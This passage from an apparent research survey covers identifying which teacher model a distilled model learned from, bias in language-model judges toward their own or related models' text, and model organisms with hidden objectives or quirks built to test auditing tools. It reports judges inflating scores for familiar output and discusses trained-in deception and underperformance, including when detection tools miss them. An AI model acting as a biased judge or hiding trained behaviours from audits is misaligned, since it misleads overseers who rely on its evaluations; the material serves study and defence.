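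In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as the student. The five candidate teachers were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. Each wrote training text for summarising, question answering and following general instructions.

A student's text often did not have its lowest perplexity under its own teacher. Gemma, for example, gave surprisingly high perplexity to its own student's summaries. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each teacher's did no better, with an average AUC of about 0.52. AUC is the probability that a correct match scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

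Wadhwa and colleagues then replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The tired nurse slept" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They trained a simple classifier on the most common sequences of four parts of speech. The table compares the share of student texts that this classifier matched to the right teacher with the share matched by a classifier that used words and phrases. Guessing would score 0.20.

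| Task | Words and phrases | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Medical summaries | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Film review summaries | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| QuaRel (qualitative reasoning) | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The most common verdict across a few hundred texts is almost always right if the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the wrong teachers. In practice, the errors can all favor the same wrong teacher, and then more text doesn't help. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* applied the part-of-speech classifier to 12 models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, using 200 answers from each model for every set of prompts. The classifier identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for nine of them on mathematics prompts but for only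 one on conversation prompts.

### Why raw perplexity fails

The average surprisal of the student's text under a candidate model is the student's own entropy plus the student's divergence from that candidate. The entropy is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest perplexity is the one from which the student diverges least, which is not necessarily the teacher.

The candidate teachers' perplexities are not directly comparable, partly because the models differ in how much surprisal they assign to text in general. A model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens assigns high surprisal to most text by other writers, while one with flatter predictions assigns moderate surprisal to nearly everything. Scores from models with different tokenizers also need a common unit, such as bits per byte.

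A weak student's mistakes can also hide its style. Suppose one token in ten is a mistake, such as a wrong name. The real teacher, A, has an average surprisal of 1.5 on the ordinary tokens and 9 on the mistakes. Candidate B has averages of 1.6 and 7. The overall averages are 2.25 for A and 2.14 for B, or perplexities of 9.5 and 8.5. B would be mistaken for the teacher because it gives more probability to the mistakes, although A predicts the other 90 percent of the text better. GPT-2 is far smaller than any of its five teachers, so it probably made many mistakes.

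### Measuring the change instead

An evaluator could correct for both problems by also scoring text that the student wrote before training. In this invented example, the evaluator has the student's answers to the same prompts from before and after training.

| Candidate | Perplexity of untuned student's text | Perplexity of trained student's text | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | −0.51 |
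| B | 9 | 8 | −0.12 |

The raw scores suggest that B is the teacher, but the log change suggests A. The subtraction removes each candidate's general score level and part of the effect of mistakes the student made both before and after training. Training may also change the student's entropy, but this shifts every candidate's score equally.

This correction is based only on reasoning, and the closest published tests each differ from it. It requires either the untuned student or a sample of its text, as well as probabilities from every candidate teacher, which rules out most closed models. Like other before-and-after comparisons, it could also mislead if the student moved towards chatbot writing in general or if the starting perplexities were unequal.

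Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested the reverse of this correction. They scored text from each candidate teacher under the student and under an earlier version of the student, then measured how much lower the surprisal was under the student. The method also works for closed teachers. They tested it on 19 students of gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.3 70B, most of them trained on about 1,000 answers. A fourth candidate, Gemma 3 27B, had taught none of the students.

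| Score | Students matched to the right teacher |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of candidates' text under the student | 2 of 19 |
| Perplexity of student's text under the candidates | 9 of 19 |
| Change in candidates' text from the untuned to the trained student | 19 of 19 |

Guessing would identify the right teacher for about five students. The first score did worse because it favours the candidate that writes the most predictable text, regardless of which one taught the student.

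The change was enough to identify the teacher after only 32 training examples. It also identified the teacher when the training prompts were about mathematics and the test prompts asked for code. The earlier version doesn't have to be the student before fine-tuning. For students built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the older Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked well, but base models without instruction tuning failed to identify gpt-oss-120b as the teacher.

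Rawat and colleagues also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of all seven publicly released students they tested. When they used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven. This is a serious limitation because companies with closed reasoning models often show only a summary of the reasoning.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, scored the student's own text without using the teacher's probabilities. They adapted a Qwen model separately to text by the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, then scored the student's answers under each version. To correct for the general level of the scores, they subtracted the unadapted model's score and compared the result with scores for text by Mistral and Llama models. The method identified the right family for all six public students whose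 developers had stated the teacher, and attributed between 63.3 and 93.6 percent of each student's texts to it. But six students are a small test, because a method that was right only 61 percent of the time would get all six right about once in 20 tries.

### When the teacher may not be on the list

Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed most of Grok's answers to ChatGPT when Grok was not an option. An evaluator could make the same mistake if the true teacher is not among the candidates, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to reject all of them.

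Rawat and colleagues require the best candidate to lead the second by a minimum margin on two sets of prompts. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution* uses a similar rule in its method, SCOUT, which needs only text. SCOUT profiles each candidate by counting the part-of-speech sequences in its answers, then measures how far the student's answers are from that profile. It compares this distance with the other candidates' distances from the same profile, so a candidate that writes much like the others gains no advantage.

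In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) compute a p-value for one suspected teacher. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on reasoning by Qwen2.5-7B and 50 on reference answers from a public dataset, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. A single answer separated the groups poorly (AUC 0.67), but 500 answers combined separated them completely.

| Method | What it needs | Teacher identified | False accusations |
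|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Student's probabilities and an earlier version | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with a teacher not used to set the margin |
| SCOUT, mathematics | Text | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | Text | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Chen and Du | Student's token predictions, its logged queries and 100 trained copies | All suspects | About 2 percent |

The low rates of false accusations are uncertain. With no errors in 19 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. The rates also depend on SCOUT's settings. SCOUT discards the 15 percent of patterns that differ least between candidates. Raising this to 25 percent produced false accusations against 13 of the 19 mathematics students, or all 19 with another way of setting the margin. At 50 percent, there were again no false accusations. An evaluator should therefore test the exact settings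 on models known not to have learned from any candidate.

Chen and Du's 2 percent figure applies to models trained on reference answers. It doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag a student trained on the outputs of a different but similar teacher. The test also assumes that the teacher's owner has identified the suspect's queries in its logs, and that the suspect's developers trained it in the same way as the copies.

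A provider can prepare for such disputes by adding a watermark, a slight bias in its model's choice of tokens that a program can detect. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector flagged 79.2 and 81.1 percent of texts by students of two watermarked teachers, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 percent of texts by control students. Rewriting the training text, further fine-tuning and testing on other subjects all weaken this kind of evidence, according to *Watermark Basins* (2026).

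### Related models, later training and mixed sources

Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates can make identification harder. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven students when the list had ten candidates, but of only one after the researchers added six other models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. Rawat and colleagues' method still identified DeepSeek-R1 for six students because it had access to the students' earlier versions. With text alone, identifying a family of models may be more realistic than identifying a single teacher.

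**Later training.** A teacher's habits can persist through a good deal of further training. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12 descendants mentioned above, though ten of them had since gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without any more of DeepSeek-R1's text. Rawat and colleagues' method also identified it for all 12 on mathematics prompts, but for only four on one set of conversation prompts and none on the other. When the earlier version of the student used for comparison had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, the method identified the teacher for only three on the mathematics prompts, because the comparison then measured only the later training. The earlier version therefore has to come from before the student was trained on the suspected teacher's text.

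Training on a second teacher's text can hide the first teacher. The SCOUT researchers trained copies of each of 18 students on 800 answers from one of two other teachers. After about 200 answers, SCOUT identified the second teacher for all 36 copies. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 new answers, then removed the second teacher from the list of candidates. SCOUT identified the first teacher for 6 of 18 students, the same as guessing. A student may therefore have trained on a teacher's text even if a test finds no trace of it.

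**Several teachers.** Dream-7B, a model that fills in a text gradually instead of writing from left to right, trained on answers by both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SCOUT's measurements showed that it had moved towards both. But the researchers already knew which teachers to look for, and a rule that names only one teacher would have missed the other. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which of several teachers contributed a student's reasoning in each subject. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would name if one writes the answers and another rewrites them. In Chen and Du's experiment, paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning weakened the evidence, though the test still flagged every suspect.

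Chatbot answers are now common on the web, so a model can pick up habits from GPT or Claude even if its developers never collected those models' answers. Comparing the model with an earlier version removes the habits that both versions share. The comparison doesn't help if the newer version also trained on more recent web pages, because the effects of the extra chatbot text would look like deliberate distillation.

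Ko and colleagues found that such resemblances are common among models with no reported teacher. Their method attributed 85.2 percent of texts by the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 to Claude and 90.6 percent of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. But it also attributed to GPT 92.2 percent of texts by the American model Grok-4.7 and between 59 and 73 percent of those by four Korean models. The method could attribute texts to only three model families. A version with five families attributed about a third of the texts by newer Gemini models to Claude, so a resemblance to Claude may partly reflect how recent models write in general.

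The choice of earlier version can also create uncertainty. Rawat and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with an older DeepSeek model and found OpenAI's o1 near the top of the possible teachers. They also tested for o1's frequent use of unusual characters by measuring how much the surprisal of o1's text rose when they replaced those characters with codes. Relative to the older model, the rise was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and only 0.06 to 0.07 for students they had trained on o1's text. A larger rise isn't necessarily stronger evidence, though. For gpt-oss-120b, the rise fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when they replaced a very old reference model with a closely related one. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary.

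### The accusations against Chinese developers

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). OpenAI also accused Moonshot that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Researchers had already pointed to a lack of evidence in July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Stylistic likeness can show that a model writes more like Claude than like the other candidates, and a comparison with a suitable earlier version can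 show that it became more like Claude during training. This can justify an investigation, but it can't show whether the company queried Claude, downloaded a public collection of its answers or trained on text by another model that had learned from Claude. It also can't show how much ability the model gained or whether anyone broke a contract. Records of who sent which requests are more direct evidence, and Rawat and colleagues note that the companies' own detection relies mainly on such records. A lack of likeness doesn't clear a developer, since a few hundred answers from another teacher may be enough to hide it.

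## Scoring a model that has taken on another's style

If a student model writes like a stronger model, people and other models may score its answers higher than they deserve. The evaluator then has to separate what the student can do from how familiar or impressive it sounds.

### Imitations of ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text, much of it from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70 percent of the largest student's answers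 as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On tests with known answers, however, broad training on ChatGPT's text didn't improve accuracy on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming or Natural Questions (a set of factual questions), and sometimes lowered it. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled Natural Questions did improve accuracy on that test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

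| Training text | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT text | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT text resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The broadly trained students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13 percent of the time before training and 81 percent after. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83 percent of the time, so the student nearly matched ChatGPT on this measure. One published answer about reinforcement learning has ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but is completely wrong.

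The raters and the benchmarks covered different tasks, though. Gudibande and colleagues removed programming questions from the crowd workers' prompts because the workers couldn't check the answers reliably. Part of the discrepancy may therefore come from student models that really were good at everyday requests and poor at everything else. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing people with a model did not solve the problem.

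Later work on reasoning changed the conclusion about ability, because Hu and colleagues' student model improved greatly on the AIME. This is consistent with the Natural Questions result, since the training text closely resembled the test in both cases. The warning about raters still applies, because a real gain in mathematics doesn't show how much of a chat score comes from style.

### Judges and their own model families

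Developers now often use a language model to judge answers, either by scoring one answer or by picking the better of two. The 2026 evidence suggests that these judges favour text from their own model family, usually by several points, but that earlier studies overstated how much they favour their own answers.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own text, only that of a relative. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average share of support that a judge from family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$ when it compares them with the other families' answers. The same-family lift for family $f$ is

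$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f).$$

The formula keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge.

| Who wrote the answers | Support from the same-family judge (percent) | Average support from the other three judges (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 |

The average lift was 6.7 points, or 3.7 without the Qwen judge. With the answers held constant, the Qwen and Yi judges both had a lift of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others instead gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

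Strict criteria don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had models judge whether answers met requirements that a program could also check, and counted how often a judge passed an answer that failed the program's check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. Its verdicts were right 97 percent of the time overall, so the ratio is large partly because the mistake was rare.

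On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations without exact answers, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, compared with the majority vote of five other judges. But the two Llama judges scored their own answers more harshly there than those of unrelated models.

### When the preferred text is better

A judge may prefer text from itself or its model family because that text is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) on mathematics, factual questions and programming, using pairs in which only one answer was correct. On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution, that solution was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time.

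A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise anyone else's wrong solution, so even the second figure doesn't prove favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and counted only the difference. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62 percent of being better, compared with about 43 percent for other models' wrong answers, an excess of 19 points. Across all the experiments, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

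That average combines judges that have a clear bias with judges that have no bias or the opposite bias. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, in cases where independent judges had preferred the other answer.

| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own answer (percent) | Excess over another model's losing answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
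| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, so it often picked its own answer when that answer was worse, even though it had no preference for its own answers. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. This probably explains why *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which supplied the data, reported less self-preference in larger models.

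The control also changes an influential early result. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could pick out its own news summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose in proportion to how well they recognised them. They caution that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference, because training a model to choose its own text when asked which summary it wrote might also make it choose that text when asked which is better. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary test with their control, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own losing summary than for another model's.

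These results are compatible with the family lift. If the replacement answers come from the judge's relatives, or from models that write like it, subtracting their scores removes any preference for the shared style and leaves only the judge's preference for its own text. A student that borrows the style would benefit from the preference that this subtraction removes.

### Judges and their students

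*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours a student model trained on the judge's own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against one another.

The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 62 percent of comparisons with Gemini's student, and Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 38 percent. The average is 50 percent, and 62 is 24 percent above 50. The calculation for Gemini's student also gives 24 percent, so the score, which averages the two results, is 24 percent.

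This is close to the real result of 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini. The real result was 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both large scores involve Gemini, so they may depend on how much its judgments differ from those of the other two judges. Repeating the experiment with a Qwen student gave the same pattern.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score (percent) |
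|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9 |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8 |

The second row means that a judge can favour a student two steps removed from it. Mixing in human answers or text from many models reduced the score roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no clear safe level. Training on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, instead of on their text, gave a score of only 5.2 percent.

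Both judges compare the same two students, so a difference in the students' quality can't produce the score by itself. The judges' ability to recognize their own students can't easily explain it either. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, while a small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4 percent of the time. The answers therefore carried a clear stylistic trace that affected the judges' scores even though the judges couldn't identify its source.

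### From training text to a higher score

The usual explanation is that a student trained on a teacher's text picks up the teacher's style. A judge related to the teacher then assigns the student's answers a lower perplexity, and this familiarity raises the score. Strong evidence supports the first step, but the later ones are less certain.

On average, a judge assigns lower perplexity to text from its own model family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the typical perplexity over the first 400 characters was about 2 for same-family answers and 4 for the others. This may not hold for every student, since Wadhwa and colleagues found that a student's text often had lower perplexity under another model than under its own teacher.

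The link between perplexity and scores is mostly correlational. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two answers. Four of six open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written it. But three of those four were trained on ChatGPT's text, so answers by GPT models may have been unusually familiar to them. GPT-4, which showed the largest self-preference, agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent when they preferred the other. Its perplexities were not available, so the perplexity explanation remains untested for GPT-4.

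Awuni and colleagues estimated how much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family is associated with familiarity. In an otherwise even comparison, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's expected support from 50 to about 57 percent. After they controlled for the judge's token probabilities, the figure was about 53 percent. They warn against reading this drop as the share of the preference that familiarity causes, because clear writing could both lower perplexity and deserve a higher score.

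Other results suggest that perplexity is only part of the cause. Pombal and colleagues compared answers with similarly low perplexity and found that judges were still 1.48 times as lenient towards their own code, although the ratio was close to 1 on two other tests. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge comparing English and Chinese answers. The judge's preference correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, and the judge still preferred English when that difference was held constant.

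A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality, and rewriting the answers comes closest to this. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B neutralise the style of the students' answers while keeping their meaning, which lowered the leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8 to 14.6 percent for Llama and Gemini. Changing only the wording had less effect, so tone and layout probably matter more than individual words. This is good evidence that style affects the score, but it doesn't show that perplexity is why. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students' answers, which rose from 17.8 to 18.7 points.

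### Checking a judged score

Suppose we train two copies of the same base model, student A on text from model family A and student B on text from family B. Three judges compare their answers to 1,000 new prompts. The numbers in the table are invented. They show student A's win rate in percent, before and after a fourth model rewrites all the answers in one style. The last two columns give each judge's perplexity on the original answers.

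| Judge | Win rate, original | Win rate, rewritten | Perplexity, student A | Perplexity, student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 64 | 55 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Family B | 46 | 51 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Family C | 54 | 53 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Both students also solve 41 percent of a set of mathematics problems that a program marks.

A developer who used only the family A judge would report a clear win for student A. But the judges disagree by 18 points on the original answers and by only 4 on the rewritten ones, so most of the disagreement depends on style. The judges from families A and B each assign a lower perplexity to the student trained on their own family's text. The family C judge assigns both students about the same perplexity, and its 54 percent result for student A is 2.5 standard errors above an even split. Student A may be slightly better at chat, but nothing suggests it is better at mathematics.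 If it had solved 52 percent of the problems and all three judges had still clearly preferred its rewritten answers, the preference would look mostly deserved.

1. **Use judges from several families**, including one that supplied no training text, and report each result separately. A vote helps but doesn't remove the bias. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, a majority vote of five families cut GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for judging, but warns that overlapping training text may keep some of the bias alive.
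2. **Include tasks with exact answers** and let a program mark them, since judges can favour their own text even when the criteria are objective.
3. **Rewrite all the answers in one style**, using a model unrelated to the judges or the teachers. Check that the rewriting hasn't corrected mistakes or removed content, and report the original scores too.
4. **Report the judge's perplexity beside its score.** Compare perplexities only within a row, since the judges' tokenizers differ. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on answers it finds very familiar, but this could also penalise answers that are familiar because they are clear.
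5. **Show every pair in both orders.** In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55 percent of the verdicts changed when the order did. Counting those pairs as ties removes the effect of order, but it can also hide a real preference.
6. **Have people judge a sample of the answers**, with experts for anything that needs checking. Li and colleagues used a separate set of examples to adjust GPT-4's verdicts, which lowered its bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

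## Studying trained-in behaviour when another model wrote the training text

Safety researchers often train a model to show a known behaviour, such as flattering users or hiding a goal, and then test whether some method can detect it. They call such a model a model organism. If another model wrote the training examples, the organism may also pick up that model's phrasing, response length and layout. Researchers can then mistake the copied style for part of the behaviour. The style can also make the behaviour easier or harder to detect, which distorts the test.

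### Why researchers build model organisms

Language models sometimes develop unintended behaviours, such as deception or deliberate underperformance on tests. If a detection method finds nothing in an ordinary model, we can't tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. In a model organism, researchers know the behaviour is there because they trained it in. In one exercise, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and Anthropic reports that methods from the exercise informed later audits of its production models.

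Researchers commonly train in a behaviour with SFT, using either chat answers that show the behaviour or synthetic documents that treat a false claim as established fact. A model writes these documents in forms such as news articles and advertisements. In both cases, every example may have the same writer and layout, so the model organism can learn that writer's style and the layout along with the behaviour.

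Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, give an example of side effects hiding the trained-in behaviour. They compared a Gemma model's answers to 1,000 everyday prompts with those of a version fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Two automated methods found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption about gender, which the model never expressed on these prompts. With a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but one also found that average answer length had dropped from 496 to 68 tokens. A third method looked for the tokens where the models' distributions differed most, and found mainly formatting. The study had no control model, so it is unclear whether the training text or fine-tuning in general caused these changes.

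### Traces in a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads each token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that these numbers can reveal what a model organism was trained on even when it reads unrelated text. They gave 10,000 ordinary web passages to each organism and to the same model before that training. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

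$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right).$$

They then interpreted $\bar\delta_j$ in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's activations on a short artificial prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. Second, they added it to the activations while the model wrote, a method called steering. A model trained on false facts about baking predicted words such as "culinary", and when steered, it answered a request for a joke with cake-baking instructions.

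The study covered 33 organisms built from seven models. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each organism had been trained to do. The agent could also see sample answers and, in some conditions, send prompts to both models.

| What the agent received | Broad topic or better (percent of organisms) | Specific details (percent of organisms) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91 | 30 |
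| Activation results and no prompts | 82 | 24 |
| No activation results and 50 prompts | 39 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the organism's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with those of the original model. The average surprisal of the training documents rose, so the trace had helped to predict them. On ordinary web text, surprisal fell for the Qwen and Llama organisms, as we would expect if the trace were overfitting. For Gemma it rose slightly, about as much as when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

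A writer's style is also constant across the training examples, so it could leave a similar trace. The steered text resembled the training text in both format and content, but these experiments don't separate the two. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so a method's success on a narrowly trained organism may be weak evidence that it would work on an ordinary chat model.

### Diff Mining and perplexity

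Perplexity only uses the probability of the token that actually comes next in a text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead compare the tuned and base models' scores for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the method subtracts the base model's logit $\ell(v)$ for token $v$ from the tuned model's:

$$\Delta_v = \ell_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \ell_{\text{base}}(v).$$

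It lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each of the first 30 positions of about 1,000 neutral texts, then selects the tokens that appear most often across the lists.

The connection with perplexity comes from the way a model turns logits into probabilities. Dividing by the sum over the vocabulary adds the same constant $c$ for every token at a position, so

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)} = \Delta_v - c.$$

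The left side is the fall in the token's surprisal, so at any one position, the tokens with the largest logit increases are the ones whose surprisal fell most. Suppose a neutral text contains "The train left at noon", and fine-tuning has raised the probability of "cake" after "at" from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The surprisal of "cake" has fallen by 4.6 nats, so Diff Mining could list it. But the text's perplexity stays nearly the same, because the probability of "noon" has hardly changed.

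In Kocher and colleagues' tests, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of training data and unrelated text, and it helped an investigating agent more. They also tried it on an open copy of the model from the auditing exercise, which had learned 52 false beliefs about which answers reward models score highly during training. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, it found "chocolate", which matched the belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. An auditor who didn't already know about that belief would have only the word as a clue.

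Some of the tokens also reflected the form of the training documents. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens for a model trained on false facts about cake and computer code, one group consisted almost entirely of pieces of capitalised words from the headings. An auditor might waste time looking for a hidden behaviour behind such a group. Subtracting the logits of a control model trained on documents with similar headings from those of the model under study would remove most of this effect.

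### The Model Organism Lottery

The way researchers train a model organism can affect how easily a tool reveals its behaviour, even when it doesn't change how often the organism shows that behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 61 organisms based on two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations.

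The study used three training methods, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. These were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chats, SFT on synthetic documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A seventh variant worked the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used to train the original model, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise in normal development.

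An organism that mentions submarines more often may be easier to detect, whichever method produced it. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured how often each organism showed its quirk on prompts about the relevant subject. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until organisms with the same quirk and base model showed it at similar rates. On new prompts, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the organism made by the seventh method. The OLMo rates were roughly 30 percent for baking, 12 percent for Italian food and 77 percent for submarines. On unrelated prompts, the organisms showed their quirks 0.14 percent of the time on average.

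The researchers also trained 96 students on chats written by the organisms or by models instructed to show the quirk. They paired OLMo students with Gemma teachers and vice versa, because a quirk might also pass through hidden statistical patterns in the text when student and teacher share a base model, as in subliminal learning. They then matched the students' quirk rates to their teachers', or to a comparable organism's when the teacher had only been instructed to show the quirk.

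One of the inspection tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A separate model, which hadn't been told the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers.

| Models inspected | Quirk identified (percent) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1 |
| Organisms with the quirk in the original preference data | 10.8 |
| Students of organisms trained on chats | 28.9 |
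| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Students of organisms trained with DPO | 5.6 |

The average across all students of trained organisms was 16.3 percent, about 2.5 times lower than the average for the organisms themselves. Three other tools gave similar results on a smaller set of students.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms may be easy to read partly because their training text is stylistically unnatural. A student might not inherit that style, because it learns from its teacher's ordinary way of answering. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and another of their results makes it less certain by showing that model-written text doesn't always make an organism easier to read. Submarine organisms trained on synthetic examples were generally harder to read than those trained on examples from outside sources, although both had the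 same quirk rates.

Another possible explanation is that an OLMo student trained on Gemma's chats also picks up Gemma's general style. Most of the tools compare the student with the original OLMo, so they may detect this broad change and miss the smaller one due to the quirk. A useful control would be an OLMo student trained on an ordinary Gemma model's answers to the same prompts. If comparing the two students reveals the quirk much more clearly, Gemma's style was probably hiding it.

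Mixing in unrelated data gave inconsistent results. Minder and colleagues had found that even one unrelated example for every ten training examples substantially weakened the traces. In the Lottery study, which mixed equal amounts of unrelated and training data, the oracle's accuracy clearly fell in two of eight comparisons, clearly rose in two and hardly changed in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in a check on the baking quirk, so chance seems unlikely to explain most of the variation between methods. The models were small and the quirks harmless, so we can't assume that deception in a large model would follow the same pattern.

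### Whether an organism still resembles its base model

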